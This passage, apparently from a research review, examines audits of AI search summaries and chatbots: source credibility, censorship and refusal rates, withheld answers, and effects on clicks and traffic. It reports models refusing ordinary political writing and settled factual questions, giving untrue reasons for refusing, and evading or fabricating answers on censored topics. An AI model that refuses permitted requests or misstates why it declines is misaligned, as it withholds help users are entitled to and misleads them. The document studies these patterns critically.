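Other research supports the second possibility. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of the others. Aslett and colleagues found the same problem, known as data voids, in ordinary search. One advantage of chatbots is that they can draw on a debunk in a language the user doesn't read. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only debunk was in Turkish.

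The language of a question can also bias the answer, and an audit conducted only in English would miss this effect. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom.

A reply can also contain the correct information and still mislead. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. The caveat that Meta AI had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph, and NPR did not count the reply as a debunk. An audit that looked for a caveat anywhere in the text would have passed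 the reply, even though someone who read only the first paragraph would have missed it.

*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes the same weakness across three other audits. The chatbots could get facts right but fail on context and judgement, which subtly lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories. The two findings are compatible, since a direct question about a specific falsehood gives the model a claim to debunk, while a vaguer question about a conspiracy theory may require it to explain why accurate facts don't add up to a plot.

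### Two audits that disagree about Google's sources

The two large audits of AI Overviews, which differ in almost every respect, have conflicting results on the credibility of the sources cited. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility sources than ordinary search results did. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than the links on the same results page.

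| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Three rounds, October 2024 to November 2025 | March and April 2026 |
| Places | Up to 243 countries and territories | One location in the United States |
| Queries | 11,372, mostly from older research collections | 55,393 trending searches |
| Credibility rating | Media Bias/Fact Check, reduced to high or low | PC1, a score from 0 to 1 |
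| AI citations with a rating | 18.7% | 60.4% |
| Ordinary links with a rating | 20.8% | 48.6% |

Media Bias/Fact Check is a website that rates news outlets and similar sources. Aral and colleagues merged its medium and low ratings into a single "low credibility" group, so a site with a mixed record counted the same as one that promotes pseudoscience. About four in five of the sites in their results had no rating. The PC1 score combines several sets of ratings by experts and members of the public. Reuters scores 1.0, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41.

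The ratings don't seem to explain the conflict. When Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, AI Overviews still scored higher by nearly as much. AI Overviews also scored slightly higher on a third set of ratings, while a fourth, based on which news sites link to each other, showed no clear difference.

The choice of links to compare matters much more. Xu and colleagues collected every link on the first page of results, about 32 per search. Half of these led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the pages cited in AI Overviews. Because few people look at 32 links, the researchers repeated the comparison with only the links nearest the top, and AI Overviews' advantage disappeared.

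| Ordinary links included | Average score, AI Overview citations | Average score, ordinary links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First 3 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First 5 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First 10 | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

People who used to open the top search result therefore got a slightly more credible source than the average page cited in an AI Overview, but those who scrolled down to videos and Facebook posts got a less credible one. This may partly explain why the two audits conflict, if the lists that Aral and colleagues collected contained fewer social media links.

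The rest could come from differences in the queries or countries, or from changes Google made over the winter of 2025–26, and the published results can't separate these. A test that could separate them would send both sets of queries from the same places in the same month and compare the same number of links. Until then, the evidence doesn't show that AI Overviews in general use better or worse sources than search. Xu and colleagues measured a small difference for the first few links, which are the ones most people rely on.

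The audits also seem to disagree about smaller publishers. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited sites and less often to obscure ones. In Xu and colleagues' data, the five most frequent sites made up 20% of AI citations but 47% of ordinary links, so AI Overviews look less concentrated. These findings can both be true if an engine spreads its citations across several hundred large news sites, without depending on any five of them, and still leaves out small ones.

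Other research suggests that AI systems neglect local publishers. Abu-Fadel mentions one study in which chatbots' citations were concentrated among a fairly small group of British publishers, and another in which Microsoft's Copilot often bypassed regional outlets in Australia.

Aral and colleagues also report that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones than ordinary search did. This finding relies on the same ratings, which cover about a fifth of the sites. A source's political leaning also doesn't reliably indicate the answer's, since an engine can take the date of a vote from a partisan newspaper without repeating the newspaper's opinion of the result.

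Aral and colleagues found that only 50% of AI answers about Covid included references, compared with 92% of answers on other subjects. Only 74 of their queries concerned Covid, so the 50% figure is uncertain. Without references, readers and auditors cannot check where an answer came from.

### Less varied answers, from pages that keep changing

Critics of single answers worry that readers no longer see disagreement. Aral and colleagues tested something close to this by measuring how much the parts of an answer differ in meaning. They used software that turns each sentence or bullet point into a *vector*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two passages about the same thing get similar vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1. For an answer with *n* parts, the variety score is the average difference between all pairs:

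$$U = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} \left[ 1 - \cos(v_j, v_k) \right]$$

If an answer has three sentences and the cosines between the pairs are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, subtracting each cosine from 1 gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so *U* is 0.3. For ordinary results, the researchers applied the same formula to the short extracts under the links.

AI Overviews scored lower than ordinary results in every subject category. Writing in a single style might explain this, so the researchers had another model paraphrase a quarter of the sample, both AI answers and search extracts. The gap grew after paraphrasing, and it persisted when they used different software to produce the vectors.

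The finding is solid, but this measure of variety can miss differences of opinion. "Fluoride is safe at this level" and "fluoride is unsafe at this level" contradict each other, but they would probably get similar vectors because they are about the same thing. A results page can also score high because it contains a toothpaste advertisement and a page about a town called Fluoride, so some of the variety that an AI Overview removes is clutter. To find out whether it also removes dissent, researchers would have to count the positions each page presents, as Venkit and colleagues did on a small scale.

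Google's AI Overviews also often cite sites that aren't among the top results for the same search. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than a third of the sites cited in an Overview were among the first five results, and 48% were among the first ten. The cited sites that appeared nowhere on the results page were, if anything, slightly more credible than the others, and very few were social media. A reader who scrolls down to check an answer may therefore be comparing it with pages that weren't used to produce it. That could be a useful independent check, but it won't show her where the answer's claims came from.

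The sources also change from day to day. Many trending searches recurred during the 40 days, which let the researchers compare answers to the same query on different dates. The text was almost never identical. The overlap between the two sets of cited pages averaged 0.157 on the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of pages that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. If two answers cite eight pages each, this means that they share about two:

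$$\frac{2}{8 + 8 - 2} \approx 0.14$$

Trending searches often concern news that is still developing, so the pages behind an answer about fluoride might be more stable. Still, the result complicates the argument that everyone who relies on one engine will make the same mistakes. Two people who ask the same question a few days apart may get answers based mostly on different pages. They will make the same mistake only if the pages agree or the error comes from the model itself. An audit also samples a system that might answer differently the next day, and a screenshot of one wrong answer is weak evidence of what most people saw.

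### From a wrong answer to a false belief

An audit counts an error once, however many people it misleads. The number of people who come to believe an error is roughly

$$\text{people who ask} \times \text{share who read the answer} \times \text{share newly convinced}$$

Suppose 100,000 people ask when a festival starts, half of them read the AI answer, and 10% of those readers come to believe a wrong date. The answer has misled 5,000 people. If 500 people ask about a rumour concerning a candidate, all of them read the answer, and 80% come to believe a false claim in it, that answer has misled 400. An audit would score the two answers the same, and it couldn't show that the 400 might matter more if they all live in one closely divided district.

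In the reasonable part of Google's reply to NPR, spokesperson Davis Thompson called the test questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a good reason not to treat NPR's failure rates as the share of all searches that mislead people. But it does little to weaken the comparison between chatbots and search engines, because both faced the same questions, and people do ask rare questions when a false story starts to spread.

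Experiments give some idea of the last term in the formula. Li and Aral found that references raised trust whether or not they were valid, so readers probably don't discount the unsupported claims in an AI Overview. In Spatharioti and colleagues' vehicle experiment, people followed wrong answers as readily as right ones, but the same may not be true of a voter who already distrusts the candidate. Xu and colleagues say their audit could not determine whether errors "propagate into belief". Researchers could find out by recording the answers that volunteers receive in ordinary use, checking them for mistakes, and later asking the same people about the facts involved.

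Audits can also change the systems they measure. Google told NPR that it had already updated some of the responses, and DuckDuckGo said that it continuously fixes answers that users flag. Bing no longer produces an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft, so people who ask about those false stories would get only links, and anyone who repeated the test would find fewer errors there.

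## Audits of which questions go unanswered

Bing stopped summarising some stories after NPR's test, and someone who searches for one of them can't tell that a summary is missing. Audits can find such gaps by asking many questions and recording which get no answer. Open refusals are easy to count because the user sees them. Researchers can detect a withheld answer only when a similar search does get one, so the result depends on which searches they treat as similar.

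### China's rules and 145 political questions

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before releasing a service that could sway public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed that registration. The regulator also checks how models answer politically sensitive questions.

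In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked, and events censored on social media. They asked nearly every model each question 100 times, each time in a separate conversation.

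When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan declined to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models declined between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, but the two from 2025, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, differed just as clearly, since GPT-4o never declined.

These rates depend on what counts as a refusal. The much lower figure for DeepSeek in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* covered only errors and empty replies. Pan and Xu also counted short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", and they used different questions.

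### Separating censorship from other causes

Chinese models might decline to answer more often for reasons unrelated to the rules. Their developers might have less money or computing power, or might build more cautious products in general. The models are also trained on text from the Chinese web, where censors have been deleting material for decades, so they may contain little information about the forbidden subjects.

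To test whether general weakness or excessive caution explained the refusals, Pan and Xu selected 30 less sensitive questions on subjects that people can look up on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. A weak or overly cautious model should decline these 30 about as often as the rest, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. The researchers compared them with the full set of 145, which includes the 30, so the contrast with the sensitive questions alone must be even larger.

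This comparison can't rule out gaps in the training data as the cause, because censors delete text on the same sensitive subjects. Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, most of the difference should have disappeared in English. Models declined somewhat more often in Chinese, but the effect of language within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The test is imperfect because a model asked in English still draws on what it learned from Chinese text.

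The version of ChatGLM in the study declined to answer least often of the four Chinese models. Its release before the rules took effect could explain this, but its academic origins could explain it equally well. Pan and Xu say they have not proved that the rules caused the refusals. Deliberate restriction still seems the best explanation for much of the gap, because each alternative is inconsistent with at least one of the comparisons.

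### Wrong answers in place of refusals

Pan and Xu also checked for replies that missed every key part of the correct answer. DeepSeek gave these about 22% of the time. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8% of the time, within the 6% to 10% range of the American models, so this problem was not common to all the Chinese models. The wrong answers came in three forms:

- **Denying the premise.** Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law.
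- **Avoidance.** Asked about internet censorship, a model wrote that the government manages the internet lawfully to create a "clean space". It left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites.
- **Fabrication.** A model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The fabrication may be an ordinary mistake by a model with little information about Liu. Avoidance is probably the most effective of the three at shaping belief, because the reader gets a fluent answer that may contain no false statement. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know the history often ask such questions only to test the system. Someone who wants to know who Liu was is more likely to believe the reply.

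Filters can also block harmless questions. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The study may understate the filtering that users of the consumer apps encounter, since the researchers connected to the models directly. When they tried Ernie Bot by hand, it responded to some questions by suggesting a change of topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the chat history.

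### Protest flyers and limericks

Western models also decline some political requests more than others. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares requests about five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with requests about five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of those laws apply.

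| Request | Declined, restrictive countries | Declined, permissive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick | 34% | 14% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion on a leader or government | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence, or satirise it in a limerick | 92% | 94% |

*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a 45% refusal rate for China on flyers and limericks. These are writing tasks, and a person who wants a flyer against a government has usually made up her mind about it. The 34% is therefore better evidence of whom AI will help to speak than of what people learn when they ask a question.

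Refusal rates did not differ on the opinion questions, which are closer to ordinary searches. But the Board counted a reply as a refusal if it gave both sides equal space without a yes or no, which many readers would call a good answer to "Should I support the Japanese government?"

When models did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries than in the permissive ones. Of the replies that advised against it, 133 of 232 mentioned risk for the restrictive countries, compared with 18 of 145 for the permissive ones. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers about the Chinese authorities sided with them. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed both patterns.

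The averages also hide large differences between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick. GPT-5.2 declined just under a quarter of them for both groups of countries. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 16% for permissive countries and 59% for restrictive ones, and Gemini 3 Pro declined 1% and 30%. The Board's separate figures for Taiwan contradict some of these rates, apparently because of swapped labels for several Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, so the rates for those models may be unreliable.

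Taiwan is also a problem for the idea that models copy local law, because it protects free speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten countries. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive countries. Models may be reacting to how contentious a subject is, and restrictive laws may be common in the countries that people argue about most. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, but with only five countries in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 27.

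The models often gave untrue reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of five requests for a flyer about Turkey's president, once claiming a rule that covered any political figure in any country. But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro said it did not produce material attacking world leaders when the subject was Xi Jinping, but it always did so for Trump. A stated reason can keep a reader from treating a refusal as evidence of a cover-up, but only if the reason is true. The Board could not determine why the models refused, though the causes might include training data, safety training or deliberate policy.

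### Elections and conspiracy theories

Some limits on what chatbots will answer are deliberate and public. Google described its 2024 limits on Gemini's answers about elections as a precaution on an important subject, and Microsoft's Copilot had similar limits. In June 2024, WIRED asked both chatbots who had won the 2020 American presidential election. Both declined to answer and suggested a web search, while other leading chatbots correctly named Joe Biden.

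In *Just Asking Questions* (2026), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues measured how widely Google's limits applied. In the last two months of 2024, they asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, from the Kennedy assassination to the claim that Trump had rigged the 2024 election. They phrased the questions as a casually curious person might. Gemini gave its stock refusal to 36 of roughly 90 questions, and no other chatbot gave stock refusals often.

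Gemini's refusals were less useful than Perplexity's answers, which usually corrected the false claim and pointed to reliable sources. But refusing was better than answering as the "Fun Mode" of xAI's Grok-2 Mini did. Its answers included jokes about whether Trump had rigged the vote and left the question open. On the September 11 attacks, they sent users to websites that promote the conspiracy theory.

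FitzGerald and colleagues think companies build their safeguards topic by topic, though they inferred this from the chatbots' replies alone. The chatbots firmly rejected racist theories and claims about Barack Obama's birth certificate but were much more willing to entertain theories about Kennedy's death, though the Kennedy case does have real open questions. They countered the theory slightly more often when the question was leading (78% of replies) than when it was neutral (73%). Companies have since replaced all of these models.

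The 2024 limits are a poor guide to current products. Gemini 3 Pro wrote protest flyers about Trump every time the Oversight Board asked in 2026. However, the Board tested the model without the filters that a company can add to its app.

### Covid answers before and after January 2025

The best-known case of withheld answers is Covid. Aral and colleagues ran 74 Covid queries from seven countries and found that the share receiving an AI answer rose from 1% in late 2024 to 66% in 2025. The 1% amounts to about six answers in 518 searches, but the jump is far too large to be chance. General growth in AI answers can't explain it either, because the answer rate for other health queries rose by only 42% over the same period, to about 72%. Google seems to have stopped treating Covid as an exception.

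Aral and colleagues give a political explanation. They say the Biden White House pressed platforms to curb Covid misinformation, and that the Supreme Court largely upheld its right to do so in *Murthy v. Missouri*. After Trump reversed the policy by executive order on his first day back in office, they say, AI answers about Covid jumped "almost overnight".

The legal part of this account is wrong. The Court ruled 6–3 in June 2024 that the two states and five social media users who sued lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. The justices did not rule on the substance of the states' claims, according to MTSU's *Supreme Court rules for Biden administration in social media dispute*, so they neither approved nor condemned the White House's conduct.

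One reason for the ruling, Howe reports in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*, was that Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw no "concrete link" between officials' actions and the restrictions the plaintiffs complained of. Aral and colleagues don't show such a link for the Covid finding either. They offer no evidence that any official discussed AI Overviews with Google, and the executive order was addressed to the federal government, not to search companies.

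Their data also can't show that the change happened overnight. The 2024 searches ended on 8 November and the next round began on 28 August 2025, so Google could have made the change on any day in between, including before the inauguration. Google says it holds back answers on rapidly evolving subjects, and by 2025 Covid was no longer an emergency. Its models had also improved. Politics may have played a part, but showing that would require at least a daily record of the same queries through January 2025.

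### Why estimates run from 8% to 81%

To tell whether Google is withholding answers on a subject, researchers need to know how often it answers in general. Published answer rates vary widely. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran several sets of queries in December 2025. The table compares their results with those of the two large audits, using only American figures.

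| Searches | Date | Answer rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the 900 adults searched for | March 2025 | 18% | Chapekis and colleagues |
| Older research collections | Late 2024 | 42% | Aral and colleagues |
| The same collections | 2025 | 67% | Aral and colleagues |
| A public collection of real searches | December 2025 | 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Trending searches | December 2025 | 8.1% | Grossman and colleagues |
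| Trending searches | March and April 2026 | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |

The mix of queries accounts for most of the spread. In the data of Xu and colleagues, Google answered 64.7% of searches that began with a question word and 9.5% of the rest. Only 7.6% of their searches were questions, compared with about two-thirds of those that Aral and colleagues used. If Xu and colleagues had used the same mix, their overall rate would have been

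$$0.665 \times 64.7\% + 0.335 \times 9.5\% \approx 46\%$$

This change alone would close about 60% of the gap between 13.7% and 67%. Punctuation and question words explain only part of the difference, because people who write questions usually want an explanation, while people who type "facebook" want a website. When Grossman and colleagues turned 1,000 questions into keywords on the same subjects, the answer rate fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%.

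Google also answered newer searches less often. It answered 4.8% of those that had begun trending within the previous five days, compared with 12.7% of older ones. Grossman and colleagues suggest that this is a safeguard, and one of their examples shows why Google might want it. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview said Paul had won, and the only cited source that supported this was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

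Date and country explain some of the remaining differences. The rise from 42% to 67% was measured with identical queries, so it reflects changes at Google. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), the answer rate was 81% for searches from the United States and 65% for searches from Germany. Aral and colleagues got AI answers 7.4% of the time in Iceland and never in France, and by 2025 a searcher's country was a better predictor than the topic of whether an AI answer would appear.

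The 18% figure is the best estimate of the share of people's actual searches that led to an AI answer, because it includes searches for a website or a shop. But it is out of date, and the researchers collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the original searches. The higher figures are more relevant to someone who asks whether a city should add fluoride to its water, because a long question about a subject that isn't breaking news is likely to produce an AI Overview.

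### Does Google avoid politics?

The same differences in queries make the finding about political topics harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues got AI Overviews for 7.5% of trending searches about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government, compared with 13.7% overall. They take this as a sign of editorial discretion. But sport (9.8%), travel (8.7%), and beauty and fashion (3.5%) were also below the overall rate, and few people would call those topics sensitive. The rate for health, where mistakes can be dangerous, was 26.6%.

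Political searches may have gotten AI answers less often because they were short. Across all topics, two-word searches got an AI answer only 3.4% of the time, and a politician's name is usually two words. Xu and colleagues' rates by topic aren't broken down by search length or story age.

Grossman and colleagues got a very different result when they asked Google what each member of Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Google answered 93.8% of these questions. It also often answered debate questions, such as whether the military should use robots, and 33.4% of those answers opened by agreeing or disagreeing. Google evidently has no general rule against answering political questions, so any restriction must be narrower, perhaps covering breaking news or particular accusations.

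Journalists have found apparent examples of narrow restrictions by comparing nearly identical searches. The Verge reported in September 2025 that Google showed no AI Overview for a search asking whether Trump had signs of dementia, but showed one for a similar search about Biden. Google replied that AI answers don't appear for every query. Paired searches are a good way to detect withheld answers because they keep the wording constant. But a few searches on one day can't rule out chance, and the two men's health was not equally newsworthy at the time. Researchers could run hundreds of such pairs, with politicians from both parties, every day for several weeks.

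### Summaries that companies withdraw

Companies also remove answers after bad publicity. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for factors such as age and sex. Specialists warned that people with serious liver disease might wrongly conclude they were healthy. Google then stopped showing summaries for the searches the newspaper had named, but slightly reworded searches still produced them. Google said it did not comment on individual removals.

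Removing the summary protected people who searched for the exact words the newspaper printed, but it didn't correct the answers Google gave people who worded their search differently. It also didn't notify people who had already read the faulty version. A correction at the top of the page would have reached at least those who searched again. Bing's response to NPR has the same weakness, since people can ask about a false story in many different ways.

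### When declining is the more honest course

An engine that doesn't have a reliable answer misleads people if it writes a confident one anyway. The boxing result is a harmless case, and the liver tests are a serious one. Suppose a correct answer does an amount of good *g* compared with showing only links, a wrong one does an amount of harm *h*, and the answer has a probability *p* of being right. Answering does more good than harm on average only if

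$$p > \frac{h}{g + h}$$

If a mistake about a festival date does as much harm as a correct date does good, the engine should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake about a blood test does 19 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the engine should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. A company that applied this rule would decline more often on medicine and voting procedures than on sport, even with equally good sources, and it would be unfair to call that censorship.

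Accuracy cannot settle questions of opinion, such as whom a person should support. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and the Oversight Board found that the Claude models often declined to take sides and gave facts or several viewpoints instead. xAI says it aims to maximise users' control, and Grok 4 Fast almost always gave the yes or no answer that the Board requested. Either approach is defensible if users know which one a model takes.

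The case for declining is much weaker when the company knows the answer. Google and Microsoft knew who had won the 2020 election, so their chatbots' refusals to say can't have reflected uncertainty. Blocking all election questions is easier than exempting those about settled facts, and in 2024 the companies may have thought it reasonable to leave some settled questions unanswered to avoid errors about polling places. But voters who had heard that the election was stolen and asked one of these chatbots whether it was true got no correction.

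## What people do with AI answers in everyday use

The effect of a slanted or missing answer depends on how people use AI answers outside experiments. They may read the summary and stop, scroll past it, or open a link to check it. Browser software and traffic logs record some of this behaviour, and researchers survey people about the rest.

### Hiding AI Overviews for two weeks

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran the field experiment that gives the best evidence on clicks. Early in 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. It also assigned them by chance to one of three groups:

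- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

More than 95% of the people whose summaries had disappeared either noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown them a summary, about 42% of searches. This let the researchers compare the same kinds of search with and without a summary. The table shows clicks to outside websites, excluding advertisements.

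| | Google as usual | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered a summary** | | |
| Clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no click | 50% | 47% |

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that when Google had a summary to show, showing it reduced clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. The April draft gave these figures as 38% and 33%. When Google had no summary, both groups in the study saw the same page, and the small differences between them could be due to chance.

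The summary changed the outcome of about 18 in every 100 of these searches. More than half would have ended without a click even without the summary, so this amounts to an increase of about a third in zero-click searches. Over the two weeks, people without summaries opened about 7.6 more pages each, or roughly one more every two days, but did not search noticeably more or less often.

Nearly all of the effect on clicks came from summaries at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Summaries lower down made no difference. Xu, Dash and colleagues similarly found a weaker effect on attitudes when they moved a summary down the page. But in this study Google chose the positions, and it may put summaries lower on searches where people want a particular website.

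### Fewer pages, equal satisfaction

People with and without summaries rated Google almost identically, at about 4 out of 5, for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries reduced visits to publishers without measurably improving users' experience. But participants rated Google as a whole, and most searches in both groups had no summary. Saving a few seconds on some searches might not change anyone's rating of a product they had used for years.

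The ratings also show that people who opened fewer pages didn't feel less well informed. Critics of single answers would expect this, but it would also happen if the unopened pages had nothing useful to add.

Agarwal and Sen report in ProMarket that people stayed on the websites they still opened for about as long whether or not they had seen AI summaries. This seems to contradict Google's claim that AI Overviews send websites higher-quality visits.

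The AI Mode results are much less reliable because many people dropped out of that group. Some removed the extension, and others installed a different one that forced Google to show plain links. Those who stayed rated their searches at about 3 out of 5 and clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. The people who stayed probably minded AI Mode least, so the true ratings may be worse. The experiment also forced AI Mode on people for every search, including searches for a shop or a login page, so their dislike is weak evidence of how people feel when they choose it for a complicated question.

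Agarwal and Sen's preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists clicks, scrolling, time and satisfaction as outcomes, but not what people learned or concluded. The experiment confirms that hiding the summary leads people to open more pages, but it is still unknown whether those pages would have changed anyone's mind.

### Browsing logs and cited sources

The Pew Research Center's browsing data show a similar pattern in a more representative group of Americans. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. People ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. A session counted as ended if the person left the browser for at least five seconds, so this would include someone who switched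 to another program to write down the answer.

This comparison doesn't establish that summaries caused the difference in clicks, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than others. Someone who types a full question may want a single fact and be unlikely to click a link, with or without a summary. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but they could not adjust for what people wanted to know.

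Agarwal and Sen's data give some idea of how misleading such a comparison is. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with a summary averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63, a gap of 40%. The gap in their randomized comparison was 38%. In that sample, differences between the searches that get summaries and those that don't had little effect on the gap, which makes it more likely that summaries caused much of the gap in Pew's data too.

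People rarely open the sources an AI Overview cites. Chapekis and colleagues recorded a click on a cited link in only 1% of visits, although they counted no more than three links per summary. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside the summaries received about 8% of all clicks. Li and Aral found that citations raise trust even when the links are broken or made up. If almost nobody opens the links, people will seldom lose trust in a company because its links are invalid.

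### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) measured how Google's AI Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia from search engines. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year, so they compared search-engine visits to English Wikipedia articles with those to the German and French versions of the same articles, from December 2023 to December 2024. Each comparison covered about half a million articles.

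After the launch, search visits to English Wikipedia articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones. The estimated loss for English Wikipedia is about 100 million visits a month.

This is much smaller than the 39.8% drop in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but it averages over many readers who never saw a summary. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If all the loss occurred there, American search visits fell by about 13%:

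$$\frac{5.14\%}{0.40} \approx 13\%$$

The 5.14% figure is the average of the two estimates. If summaries appeared on a third of the American searches that would have led to Wikipedia, each summary would have cut visits by about 39%. Nobody knows the actual share, and Google launched the feature in several other countries during 2024, so this calculation shows only that the two studies can both be right.

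The Wikipedia result assumes that English traffic would otherwise have kept pace with German and French traffic. The estimated effect is distinguishable from zero only if the languages would otherwise have drifted apart after May by no more than 35% or 40% of their largest drift beforehand. A comparison with Japanese gave a drop of 16.5%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison language.

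It is hard to tell how a lost visit to Wikipedia affects public belief. The reader misses the full article, including any section on criticism or controversy, but may have read a summary based on it. The traffic data can't show what the reader would have read beyond the first paragraph.

### Who gets news from chatbots

Far more people read AI summaries than use chatbots for news. For Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% weren't sure. About half (49%) used chatbots, and about four in ten of all adults used them to search for information. McQue's article, which seems to describe the same survey, reports that last figure as a share of chatbot users, which makes the habit look about half as common as it is.

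Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots depend on how the question is worded. The table compares the February survey with Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (August 2025) and Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covers dozens of countries.

| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
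| Pew, August 2025 | Get news from chatbots often or sometimes | 9% |
| Pew, August 2025 | Get news from chatbots at least rarely | 25% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Use chatbots for getting news | 13% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Use chatbots for news weekly | 10% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Chatbots are their main source of news | 1% |

According to the Reuters Institute, weekly use rose from 7% to 10% in a year. It was highest among the youngest adults (17%), people extremely interested in news (19%), and people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%). Many of these people already have firm opinions and other sources, so they should be harder to influence. In the experiments, people who knew more about a subject generally changed their views less. AI Overviews also reach people who don't seek out news, so a slant in them might affect more people whose views are unsettled.

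AI summaries have less reach for breaking news, where Google withholds some of them. The Reuters Institute notes that searches about a story's background can still produce one.

### Distrust with heavy use

Americans are using AI more but remain pessimistic about it. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 40% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected it to do good. Adults under 30 were the most likely both to use chatbots (66%) and to expect harm (48%).

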